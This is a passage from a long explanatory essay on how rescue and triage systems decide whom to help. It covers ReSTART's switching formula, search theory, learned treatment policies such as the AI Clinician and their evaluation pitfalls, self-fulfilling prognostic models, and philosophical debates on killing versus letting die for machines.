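Argon and colleagues tested this rule on thousands of random scenarios in which urgent patients took longer to treat. When patients were dying about as fast as the team could treat them, always taking the most urgent first reached an average of 18% fewer patients than the best possible policy, and 57% fewer in the worst scenario. The rule that compares expected deaths reached about 0.05% fewer on average. When patients could wait a long time, the choice of policy mattered much less.

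In the three-casualty case, the reason for passing over the most urgent person is different. Every treatment takes one slot, but A has only a 0.30 chance of surviving even with immediate care. Argon and colleagues allow for this in an extension that weights each patient by the chance of surviving after treatment. The most urgent patient is then guaranteed to go first only if they also have the shortest treatment and the best chance of surviving after it.

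Mills, Argon and colleagues (2014), in *ReSTART*, turned this line of research into a rule that responders can use with START's existing colours. START moves all red ("immediate") patients before any yellow ("delayed") ones. ReSTART adds a time at which to switch from red to yellow:

switching time = T − (D × R) / (2 × V)

D is the number of yellow patients, R the round-trip time to hospital, V the number of ambulances and T the time at which yellow patients' chances of survival start to fall faster than those of red patients. Moving all the yellow patients takes D × R / V, so the formula gives a start time early enough for about half of them to have left by time T. If the result is zero or less, yellow patients go first from the beginning.

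In one invented example, a shooting leaves 30 red and 30 yellow patients, the round trip takes 30 minutes and T is 67 minutes. With 12 ambulances, the switch from red to yellow patients comes at 29.5 minutes. With six, the formula gives −8 minutes, so the yellow patients go first. With 21, the switch would come only after the last red patient has left, so the order is the same as under START.

In 9,000 simulated incidents, ReSTART cut deaths among red and yellow patients by an average of 8.5% to 9.3%, depending on the mix of injuries, though in a few incidents it did slightly worse than START. These gains are far smaller than the Sacco method's, perhaps partly because the simulations counted Sacco scores of 4 to 8 as red, which is closer to START's real rules. The rule depends on T, and the researchers knew of no data for estimating it. Mills, Argon and Ziya had worked out the mathematics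 in an earlier paper, *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents*, by treating patients as a continuous flow. The policy they derived beat START in every scenario they simulated there.

Classifying patients also takes time that a lone medic could spend on treatment. Sun, Argon and Ziya (2017), in *Patient Triage and Prioritization Under Austere Conditions*, examine when classification is worth that time. They measure the harm of waiting by each patient's lost chance of survival, so minimising the total harm minimises expected deaths. Once the medic knows the patients' conditions, the best order comes from multiplying each patient's rate of loss by the speed of treatment and treating the patient with the highest product first. For example, one casualty might lose two percentage points a minute and need 20 minutes of treatment, while another loses one point a minute and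 needs five. If the medic treats the faster-declining casualty first, the other loses 20 points while waiting, whereas in the reverse order the faster-declining casualty loses only ten.

Sun and colleagues find that a lone medic should start by classifying patients when there are many and skip this step when there are few. Classification delays everyone's treatment, but treating patients in a good order helps more when the queue is long. Their proof assumes that the chance of survival falls in a straight line over time. They admit that this assumption contradicts the estimates behind the Sacco method, but policies based on it still did well in simulations with more realistic survival curves.

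### Finding people before they die

All these models start with casualties whose positions the responders know. Search has its own theory, which grew out of the work of the mathematician B. O. Koopman. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) sums it up in one formula:

probability of success = probability of containment × probability of detection

Containment means that the missing person is in the area searched, and detection means that the searchers find the person if they are there. If an area has a 0.75 chance of containing the person and a sweep has a 0.6 chance of detecting someone who is there, the sweep has a 0.45 chance of success. If it finds nothing, the planner lowers the area's containment figure to 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. A second sweep with a 0.7 chance of detection then adds 0.21, which brings the overall chance of success across both sweeps to 0.66.

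The Coast Guard guide defines the goal of search planning as maximising the probability of success. The resulting plan is only as good as the planner's estimates. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) distinguishes a search plan's actual chance of detection from the chance the planner believes it has.

Even with perfect estimates, maximising finds is a different aim from maximising survivors. The Coast Guard guide notes that survivors' chances often fall quickly with time, but its formula has no term for this. Suppose a missing kayaker has a 0.6 chance of being on the shore and a 0.4 chance of being in cold water. A drone needs an hour to search either place and has a 0.8 chance of detecting the kayaker if they are there. Searching the shore first gives a 0.48 chance of finding the kayaker within the hour, against 0.32 for the water, so a planner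 maximising the chance of a find starts with the shore.

Suppose that a kayaker on the shore has a 0.95 chance of surviving if found in the first hour and 0.90 if found in the second. In the water, the chances are 0.70 and 0.10. Searching the shore first gives a 0.49 chance of finding the kayaker in time to survive (0.48 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.10). Searching the water first gives 0.66 (0.32 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.90). After two hours, both plans have a 0.80 chance of having found the kayaker, so they would look equal if we counted only finds.

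If the drone has fuel for only one hour, the planner also needs the survival chances of people who are not found, just as the triage sum needs those of untreated patients. If a kayaker on the shore would have a 0.80 chance of surviving without being found, searching there adds only 0.48 × 0.15, or about 0.07, to the chance of survival, whereas searching the water adds 0.22 if nobody there survives without being found.

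### What recent rescue planners maximise

Recent work on rescue robots often maximises something other than the number of survivors. Khanal, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Model-Based Multi-Robot Planning for Time-Critical Search and Inspection Under Uncertainty*, use a neural network to estimate from noisy sensor data which places are likely to need urgent attention. A planner then sends robots to those places while keeping travel time low. In simulation, this method did at least 16.3% better than the alternatives with one robot and at least 26% better with three or five. But its objective accounts only for whether a place needs attention, not for how much a visit would help.

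*DC-Ada* (2026) trains teams of four simulated robots with rewards for finding victims, rescuing them and covering new ground. Each victim's health falls over time to encourage speed, and a robot rescues a victim by getting close enough. A run ends in success once the team has rescued two victims, so saving a third would not raise the success rate.

Designers who reward coverage assume that more exploration leads to more rescues. In *PA-SaR*, Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that this is not always true, because robots must also lead the people they find to an exit. The researchers compared robots that always lead with robots that adapt their guidance to the victim. The adaptive robots rescued more people, but the researchers detected no fall in deaths. A designer who counted only rescues would have thought that adapting the guidance saved lives.

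Ambulance planning models more often maximise the number of survivors directly. *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (2025) describes a model by Shin and Lee that decides which patient to move next, and to which hospital, to maximise the expected number of survivors. *Reasoning about Medical Triage Optimization with Logic Programming* (2025) presents GuardianTwin, a military system built to maximise casualty survival, but notes that the right criterion depends on the situation. In "reverse triage", for instance, the criterion is how soon a soldier can return to duty. Designers of a system that can switch between such criteria also need to decide who may switch them.

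### What the sum leaves out

The sum treats the number of casualties as known, which it seldom is in the first hour. In the shooting example with 12 ambulances, ReSTART moves red patients first for 29.5 minutes. If responders then find another 24 yellow patients, the switching time drops just below zero, so yellow patients should have gone first from the start. Recalculating helps with later decisions but cannot bring back an ambulance that has already left. Some planners prepare for this with robust optimisation, which looks for a plan that does reasonably well across many scenarios. *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* describes one such model, which allows for uncertain travel times, triage levels and treatment times.

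A related problem is that more patients may arrive later. Argon and colleagues prove that a medical team should never stand idle while patients wait, but their model assumes that nobody else will arrive. Without that assumption, holding a slot open can save more people, as it did in the three-casualty case when another patient might come. Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Managing Admission and Discharge Processes in Intensive Care Units*, describe the same problem in hospitals. If the last bed goes to someone who could have waited or gone elsewhere, the next patient may be one who can do neither. *Optimal Hospital Care Scheduling During the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* addresses this nationally, with a scheme that treats the backlog of other patients while keeping the ability to respond to new surges of Covid-19.

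Counting the patients who would be treated in freed beds can turn an apparent loss of lives into a net gain. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients* estimates what would have happened if hospitals had applied a French triage protocol to 225 Covid-19 patients while intensive care stayed full. Withholding or withdrawing care from the lowest-priority patients would have led to 32 more deaths among the 225. It would also have freed enough bed-days to treat 92 other patients, of whom 60 would have survived, for a net gain of 28 lives.

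The sum also leaves out rescuers, who can die too. Suppose the medic in the three-casualty case has a 0.12 chance of being killed on the way back from C and faces no danger elsewhere. Counting the medic as a fourth life gives 2.68 expected survivors for B then C and 2.70 for B then A, so the best plan changes. The medic's death would also deprive future patients of care, which strengthens the case for caution. For a robot, the danger is mostly to equipment, but avoiding it can still lead to deaths if the robot searches less. Dimša and colleagues found a trade-off between avoiding collisions and completing the search.

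Finally, the sum does not account for reliability. Suppose ten casualties can leave by helicopter or by road. The helicopter has a 0.9 chance of getting all of them out alive and a 0.1 chance of crashing and killing them all. By road, each person has an independent 0.85 chance of survival. The helicopter has the higher sum, with 9 expected survivors against 8.5, even though it carries a one in ten risk of losing everyone and the road carries almost none. The sum depends only on each person's own chance of survival, so it is the same whether deaths are independent or happen all together.

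A national service that makes this choice a hundred times would save about 50 more people by always using the helicopter, which is a good argument for maximising the average. That argument is less persuasive to a village that could lose ten people in one crash, or to a commander who doubts the figure of 0.9. A designer can address that worry by maximising expected survivors only among plans with at most a 5% chance of losing more than half the group. This rule selects the road. Raising the limit to 10% would allow the helicopter, which would then be selected, so someone has to justify the limit as carefully as the objective.

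## Estimating who would benefit from help

A planner can find the best order for A, B and C because the table gives each person's chance of survival with and without treatment. A real system has to estimate those chances from past patients. Many systems estimate something simpler, the risk that a person will die, and send help to those at highest risk.

Ranking patients by their risk of death can put them in the wrong order, even if the risks are forecast perfectly. Suppose A, B and C have risks of dying without treatment of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.30. A medic who goes by risk treats A and then B. But immediate treatment adds most to B's chance of survival (0.70), followed by A's (0.30) and C's (0.25). Treating B and then A therefore saves more people on average, but treating B and then C saves even more, because C gains more than A from being treated second.

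### Risk and treatment benefit

Let Y(1) be 1 if a person would survive with treatment at a given time and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be the same for no treatment. For people with recorded characteristics x, the two quantities are:

baseline risk = 1 − E[Y(0) | x]

treatment benefit = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

E is the average over everyone with those characteristics. Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. As Sharma and Wilder (2024) explain in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, an organisation can often estimate baseline risk from records that predate a treatment. To estimate benefit, it needs outcomes for treated and untreated people who are otherwise alike.

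*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) sets out the conditions for this comparison. One is overlap, which means every kind of person must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Another is unconfoundedness, which means that among people who look the same in the data, the choice to treat doesn't depend on anything else that affects survival. A medic who treats someone because their skin looks grey, but doesn't record that, breaks this condition. A third is that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Triage breaks this third condition whenever one casualty waits for another, so a planner needs a separate estimate for each treatment time.

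Much medical software predicts the risk of death under whatever care similar people received in the past, which is neither of the two quantities. Suppose medics followed the order B then C at every earlier incident. The records would show that all people like A died, as did 10% of people like B and 10% of people like C. A model trained on these records would accurately predict the same risk of death for B and C, although immediate treatment raises B's chance of survival by 0.70 and C's by only 0.25.

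Sharma and Wilder compared targeting by risk with targeting by benefit in data from five randomised trials. The trials tested capital grants for very poor families in India, job training, licorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller school classes. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, but the relationship was weak and uncertain. Targeting by predicted benefit clearly beat targeting by risk only in the school trial. When the researchers let the ranking use people's actual outcomes, which no real system could do, targeting by benefit did better in all five trials. It usually stayed ahead even after they selectively removed data to mimic biased records.

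Benefit is therefore a better target than risk, but targeting by a poor estimate of benefit may be no better than targeting by risk. None of the five trials involved emergencies, where the difference between the two approaches could be larger because some of the people at highest risk cannot be helped.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people

Researchers in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program, which produced readable rules, produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the care was good enough to bring their death rate below average. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment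 that had kept them alive.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount this history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They found the same pattern with a newer model trained and tested on 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. The model had an AUC of 0.857, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC is the pairwise measure of accuracy that researchers also applied to the Sacco score.

The newer model adds up a visible score for each factor, so a doctor can find the asthma score and delete or reverse it. This would probably make the model less accurate on the old records, because asthmatic patients in them died less often. Someone choosing between the two versions on accuracy alone would therefore pick the more dangerous one.

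Editing also depends on someone noticing the problem. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to be protective too, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project rejected its neural networks, its most accurate models, because the researchers knew how to correct for asthma but could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

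Even missing measurements can distort risk estimates. The newer model gave a lower risk to patients without a result for blood urea, a test of kidney function, apparently because doctors skip the test for people who look healthy. A rescue robot might lack a pulse reading because the casualty is under rubble.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn which treatments work best. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. Every four hours, the AI Clinician assigns the patient to one of 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of doses. It learned entirely from old hospital records, using reinforcement learning, which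 looks for the choices that lead to the highest total reward. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

The researchers estimated that the AI Clinician's choices were better than the doctors'. They also found that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed that both kinds of evidence have serious weaknesses. The group behind the paper, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained a similar policy on the same database.

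The first kind of evidence comes from importance sampling, which estimates how a new policy would have performed by giving old patients different weights. A patient's weight is the product, over all treatment decisions, of

(chance that the new policy would choose this dose) / (chance that doctors would choose it)

If the new policy always picks a single dose, one mismatch with the doctor's choice reduces the patient's weight to zero. Suppose doctors agree with the policy on 70% of decisions. Over an average stay of 13 four-hour periods, they would agree on every decision for only about 1% of patients (0.7¹³). In Gottesman's test, an average of only 25 out of 3,855 patients counted, and those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 periods. In one version of the estimate, a policy of never treating anyone appeared to do best, because it counted only patients whose doctors had given neither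 treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

The second kind of evidence is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues found the fewest deaths where doctors' doses matched their policy's, but they found much the same pattern when they compared doctors' doses with a policy of random doses or of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most doses the policies recommended were small compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so patients whose doses were close to the recommendation tended to be healthier.

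Their policy also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Most such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The software had no data on similar patients who went untreated, so it estimated that a rarely tried option might be better.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made similar objections to the AI Clinician itself in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In most of the 500 versions of the model that its developers had built, giving no drugs scored better than what the doctors did. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their version recommended no treatment.

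Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician* (2019) that the critics had used a different model and a fraction of the data, and that one patient proves little. They agreed that the no-drug estimate counted only the healthiest patients, but pointed out that the real AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

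This answers the charge that the AI Clinician had learned to do nothing. It is a less convincing defence of the estimate, because if doctors make the recommended choice 5% of the time in each state, their treatment will hardly ever match the system's recommendations throughout a long stay. Komorowski and colleagues themselves said the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure could collapse and recover with treatment within one step, so the record might show a vasopressor given at normal blood pressure. A later simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found that fixed time steps can produce policies that perform badly when timing is irregular. Tests on records grouped in the same way do not reveal the problem.

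These difficulties persist in recent work. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) cites an earlier study whose estimate was based on the equivalent of 3.33 admissions out of 2,531.

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) describes a different fault, found using the records of 44,894 stroke patients. A learned policy appeared to beat doctors by 0.0101 on its reward scale (p = 0.0002), and the result passed a standard check for hidden confounding. But the reward depended on disability after three months, which partly reflects how ill a patient was on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from patients' initial condition, the advantage fell to 0.0025, too small to distinguish from zero.

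A randomised trial would give stronger evidence than any of these estimates. Veeva's trial listing *AI Clinician XP2* describes a study that prepares for such a trial by testing whether the AI Clinician can run in real time in working intensive care units.

### When a forecast helps to cause the death

Forecasts can also change the records that people later use to check them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body:

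1. A model predicts that patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant have less than a 10% chance of survival.
2. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a chance of at least 10%.
3. The transplant patients go without ECMO, and more of them die.
4. Their deaths enter the records and appear to confirm the forecast.
5. ECMO improves, but the hospital does not find out whether it would now save these patients, because none of them receive it.

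In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues proved that accuracy checks can miss this kind of harm. They count a model as harmful if it leaves a group of patients worse off than under the previous treatment policy. In their main example, a hospital wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and makes the model look more accurate.

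Suppose a hospital immediately treats equal numbers of people like A and people like C from the three-casualty case. With treatment, 30% of those like A and 95% of those like C survive. A model that gives everyone like A a higher predicted risk of death than everyone like C has an AUC of 0.85. The hospital then stops treating anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 50%. Everyone like A now dies, and the AUC rises to 0.98.

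A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would at first reveal the problem, since the model predicted 30% survival for people like A and none survived. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will correctly predict 0% and pass the check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not improved treatment decisions. Either the decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for people whom the treatment doesn't affect.

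A useful model can also appear to get worse. If software warns that people like B will probably die and medics treat them immediately, 90% survive and the warning looks mistaken. A hospital that judged the software by its accuracy might then switch it off. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. They show that accuracy checks can miss harm, but not how often this happens.

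When treatment is scarce, withholding it from a casualty may be the right choice but may also prevent medics from learning whether it would help. In the three-casualty case, the best plan leaves A untreated. Suppose a new technique raises A's chance in the first slot from 0.30 to 0.60 and changes nothing else. Treating A then B would now give 1.90 expected survivors, more than treating B then C, but medics who always treated B then C would never see evidence of A's improved chance.

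*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that withholding treatment because of a bleak forecast stops doctors from learning whether the treatment would have worked, even when the patient would have died anyway.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Randomising close decisions is one way to get the missing evidence. Suppose that, on current evidence, A's chance of survival if treated second is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30. The average is 0.20, so B then A and B then C both give 1.80 expected survivors. Choosing between them at random doesn't reduce expected survivors, and after 100 incidents about 50 people like A would have received treatment. That is probably enough to tell 0.10 from 0.30. If the chance is 0.30, B then A is the better plan, with 1.90 expected survivors.

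This method provides no evidence about choices that don't look close. Neither of these two plans puts A first, so a coin toss between them could not reveal the new technique's benefit. Which choices look close also depends on the estimates in question. Caruana and colleagues think it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to collect better data, though the objection is weaker when nobody knows which option is better.

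Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to a model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial can show whether the model helps overall, but it may not identify which patients benefit.

Designers can also state the treatment each forecast assumes. "A 30% chance of survival" is ambiguous, but a planner can compare "a 30% chance if treatment starts within ten minutes" with "no chance if nobody comes for an hour." The trauma experts who contributed to the Sacco method made such estimates when they predicted how casualties would deteriorate with minimal care. Learning these estimates from data requires large, detailed trials, or records of everything that influenced both treatment and survival. Responders at a disaster will rarely have time to keep these records.

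Medics may have time to record why someone went untreated. If they ran out of time, the person's outcome is evidence about survival without treatment. If they judged the case hopeless, the person was probably sicker in ways the data do not show. START's black tag covers both people whom responders expected to die and those already dead. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that software may learn to withdraw treatment by copying decisions made for patients who were moving to comfort care.

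*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This weakens the feedback loop but leaves less data, probably the least for people like A, whom doctors seldom treat.

People whom rescuers never find pose a harder problem, because they may not appear in the records. Suppose one system finds 80 of 100 casualties and 72 of those survive, while another finds 95 and 80 of those survive. The first system has the better survival rate among the people found, 90% against 84%. But if five of the 20 people the first system missed also survive, and one of the five the second missed, then 77 of the 100 survive with the first system and 81 with the second.

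*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) studies how to evaluate policies when outcomes are missing for reasons related to the outcomes themselves. Without follow-up, an evaluator can still give a range of 72 to 92 survivors for the first system and 80 to 85 for the second. Hospital lists, missing-person reports and later searches can narrow those ranges, but they work least well for people nobody has reported missing.

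## Deciding how much a failure to rescue should weigh

If the medic treats B and then C, A dies without treatment. An objective that adds up survival chances counts A's death the same as the death of someone the medic had killed, because either lowers the total by the same amount. Most people think killing is worse than letting die, even when the results are the same. A designer who agrees has a reason to give less weight to the people a system fails to help than to the people it injures.

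### Killing and letting die

The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In the first, a driver hurrying to save five people from a rising tide hears of one person in danger somewhere else. Most people think the driver may go on to the five, although the one will die. In the second, one person lies trapped on the only road to the five, and the driver can get past only by running that person over. Most people think the driver must stop, although going on would again save five people and leave one dead.

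As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Foot distinguished doing harm from allowing it by looking at the sequence of events that leads to a death. People do harm if they start such a sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they fail to stop the sequence, or if they remove something that was holding it back. Foot thought the right not to be interfered with is usually stronger than the right to be helped.

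Doing harm in this sense is different from taking an action. An actor who stays at home spoils the play by doing nothing, while a donor who phones to cancel a payment takes an action but may only be letting a starving child die. The distinction matters for software because it issues some instruction whatever happens to the casualty. Writing the code that sends the medic past A is an action, but it doesn't follow that the programmer killed A.

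Warren Quinn tried to show why the right against interference should be the stronger one. He argued that if other people could injure or kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this doesn't show anything special about interference, because ranking rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half would also give people some say over their bodies.

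In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard fills this gap with an account of what ownership requires. Your laptop is not really yours if anyone may use it at any time, or if you must type out strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it burdens you. The same goes for your body, so people need protection from harm and some freedom to refuse to help others. Neither is absolute, and Woollard holds that people personally involved in an emergency must make substantial sacrifices to prevent harm.

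James Rachels used two cases to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In the first, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the second, Jones comes in planning to do the same to his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith. When killings do seem worse than letting people die, he thought, something else about them explains it.

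Quinn answers that killing and letting die differ in how much it takes to justify them. An unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad, and neither Smith nor Jones had any justification. Quinn compares the right to keep police out of one's home with the right to keep other citizens out. Police can more easily have a good reason to enter, but if they break in without one, it is at least as bad as a burglary.

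Shelly Kagan also rejects Rachels's inference, because it assumes that each morally relevant factor adds a fixed amount to the total. But he criticizes the distinction too, arguing that nobody has drawn the line in a way that both fits people's judgments and matters morally. For example, under one test, a person merely allows a death if it would have happened had that person never existed, and otherwise kills. Suppose a king refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the test wrongly implies that the king killed him.

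Another critic, Jonathan Bennett, suggests that killing seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid. Almost anything a person might do avoids killing, but saving a particular person usually takes a particular effort. On this view, letting someone die is as bad as killing when the two are equally easy to avoid. Bennett's view would therefore leave almost no moral difference between killing and letting die for a robot that could turn left to a casualty as easily as right to its charging station.

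Judgments about such cases also shift with wording. Kahneman and Tversky described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between a certain result and a gamble. 72% chose the certain result when it was described as 200 people being saved, but only 22% chose it when it was described as 400 people dying. Some critics infer that people distinguish doing from allowing only because they feel losses more strongly than missed gains. Frances Kamm replies with the case of a driver taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes arrives. The driver may not run over a healthy person who blocks the road, even though everyone involved stands to lose a life they now have.

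The dispute matters less than it seems in most triage decisions, because Quinn and Woollard allow people to refuse help mainly to protect their control over their own bodies and belongings. A medic who has already spent the day treating casualties is not asking for that protection when choosing between A and B.

### When a rescuer must help

Some people have less freedom than others to refuse to help. A parent who doesn't feed a child allows the child to starve, in Foot's sense, but few people think this is much better than killing the child, because parents have a duty to help. Lifeguards and ambulance crews take on similar duties with their jobs, and so does a public service that puts its robots in charge of searching an area.

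A promise can have the same effect. If a dispatch system tells a caller that help is coming, the caller may stop looking for a neighbour with a car. If the system then moves the ambulance to another call without telling the caller, the caller could end up worse off than if the service had never answered. A designer can limit this harm by having the system tell callers as soon as it diverts their ambulance.

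Someone with no such duty may sometimes refuse to take a serious risk. The philosopher Joe Horton pointed out a puzzle about this permission. Suppose an off-duty nurse can reach B and C only by crossing a minefield, and treating both is no riskier than treating one. Without the nurse, the expected number of survivors is 0.90. Treating only B raises it to 1.60, and treating B then C raises it to 1.80. It seems permissible to stay away because the risk is so great, but wrong to cross and treat only B, because treating C too would require no further sacrifice. If both judgments are right, a nurse who is unwilling to treat both people apparently ought to stay away, which is worse for B and no better for C.

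Horton argues that a person willing to accept the risk can no longer use it as an excuse for helping fewer people, so the nurse should cross and treat both. Theron Pummer argues that treating only B is wrong but conditionally permissible, given that the nurse won't treat both. Both solutions keep the rule that a rescuer who can save more people without extra sacrifice should do so. A robot has no life to risk, so its designers will find it hard to defend saving fewer people once the robot is on the scene.

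A separate question is whether a casualty left behind has been wronged. Elizabeth Anscombe, replying to Foot, held that a doctor can give a scarce drug to one patient instead of several others without wronging any of them, since the doctor didn't owe it to any of them in particular. A public service owes people more than a private owner does, but it can't owe treatment to everyone when it can treat only two. It can owe A fair consideration. If the medic passes over A because A really has the least to gain, A has suffered a terrible loss but probably hasn't been wronged. If the medic passes over A because of a faulty pulse sensor that the developers never tested, A has a complaint against the developers, even if the number of survivors is the same.

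### Taking back a ventilator

A doctor who refuses a ventilator to a new patient seems to let the patient die, while taking one away from a patient already using it is more active. The Stanford entry describes a case in which a doctor has just connected one patient to a ventilator when five more arrive. All five will die without it, and the first will die if disconnected.

Philosophers classify this case in at least three ways:

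- Quinn and Bennett count every removal of a barrier to harm as doing harm, so disconnecting the patient is killing.
- Samuel Rickless counts such removals as allowing harm. He thinks they look like killing mainly when the person responsible is malicious, such as an enemy who pulls away a firefighter's net.
- Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put them in a third category, "enabling" harm. They think people must accept greater costs to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and greater costs still to avoid doing it.

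Jeff McMahan's answer is useful to a designer because it depends on the details. He counts removing help as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it and the help either needs continued effort or has not yet begun to work. He also counts several people as one provider if they act as a team, so on his view the doctor with the respirator allows harm.

Rescue robots could face each version of this case. By McMahan's test, a robot that stops pressing on a wound to help five other people merely allows the first person to bleed, because the pressure depends on the robot's continued effort. Redirecting a drone that is bringing blood to a casualty also allows harm, since the blood hasn't arrived. But a tourniquet works without further effort once it is on, so a robot that removed one to use on somebody else would do harm, even if it had put the tourniquet on itself.

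Ownership may matter too. Matthew Hanser thinks that preventing someone from being saved is no worse than letting them die, other things being equal, but that it is worse if whoever takes away what the person needs doesn't own it. On this view, a hospital could more easily justify taking its own ventilator from a patient than taking one the patient had brought from home.

Hospitals have practical reasons to treat refusing a patient a ventilator and taking one away alike. If a hospital can never take a ventilator back, whoever arrived first keeps it, and doctors may hesitate to try it on patients with uncertain prospects. But a patient who could lose a ventilator at any time has little security, and families may find removal much harder to accept than refusal.

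The weight given to a failure to rescue can decide whether a policy goes ahead. The French triage protocol for Covid-19 patients had an estimated 60 extra survivors and 32 extra deaths, a net gain of 28 lives if each life counts equally. If all 32 deaths had followed the removal of treatment and each counted double, they would count as 64 and outweigh the 60 extra survivors. The estimate combines refusals and removals of treatment, so a hospital would have to separate them before weighing them differently.

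### What changes when a machine decides

The philosopher Linda Eggert argued in 2023 that these principles may not carry over to machines. Eggert writes about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where an algorithm decides whether to harm someone and whom. On this argument, doing harm is worse than allowing it partly because of what it reveals about the person who does it. A machine has no character to reveal and may have no intentions in the ordinary sense. If that part of the wrong disappears, an act forbidden to a human might become permissible when a machine performs it, and someone could then get around a moral rule by handing the job to a robot.

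Eggert treats this as a problem to solve and suggests looking at the victim instead. A rule such as "never kill civilians" protects people because of their rights, whatever the machine's state of mind. Eggert also considers whether handing such decisions to a machine might be a new category alongside doing and allowing. It would have the moral weight of doing harm but still preserve the distinction between what people do and what merely happens. People may also have a duty to entrust these decisions only to agents who can want to get them right, which would count against delegation even when a machine causes less harm overall.

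Woollard's account gives a more definite result for rescue, because it separates the protection against being harmed from the freedom to refuse help. The protection against harm remains, because the casualty still owns their body. In Woollard's example, a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital when a trapped pedestrian blocks the road, and the car must stop, just as a human driver must. But the freedom to refuse help exists to protect the helper's own body, and an empty car or drone has no comparable claim. Society could therefore require it to help wherever it can, as a condition of letting it operate.

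A programmer might object that this demands extra work. Woollard answers that programmers already have to decide how a machine will behave in such situations, and that writing "go to the casualty" takes no more agency than writing "stay where you are". Either instruction could be technically harder to implement.

The result changes when a person is on board. Suppose a robot vehicle is evacuating C and could turn aside to shield B from falling debris. The vehicle would be putting C in danger to help B, and C, who is only lying in the vehicle, wouldn't be choosing that sacrifice. C's protection against being harmed therefore applies again.

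People who watch a machine do harm can share responsibility for it. Quinn describes a passenger on a train going to rescue five people who sees someone on the track and deliberately doesn't pull the emergency cord. Quinn counts this as doing harm, because the passenger controls the train and wants it to continue. Woollard doubts that control and intention are the right test. A driver too frightened to steer a skidding car away from a pedestrian doesn't intend to hit anyone, yet still does harm. An operator who freezes while a rescue robot rolls over a casualty is in a similar position.

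### Rules written in advance

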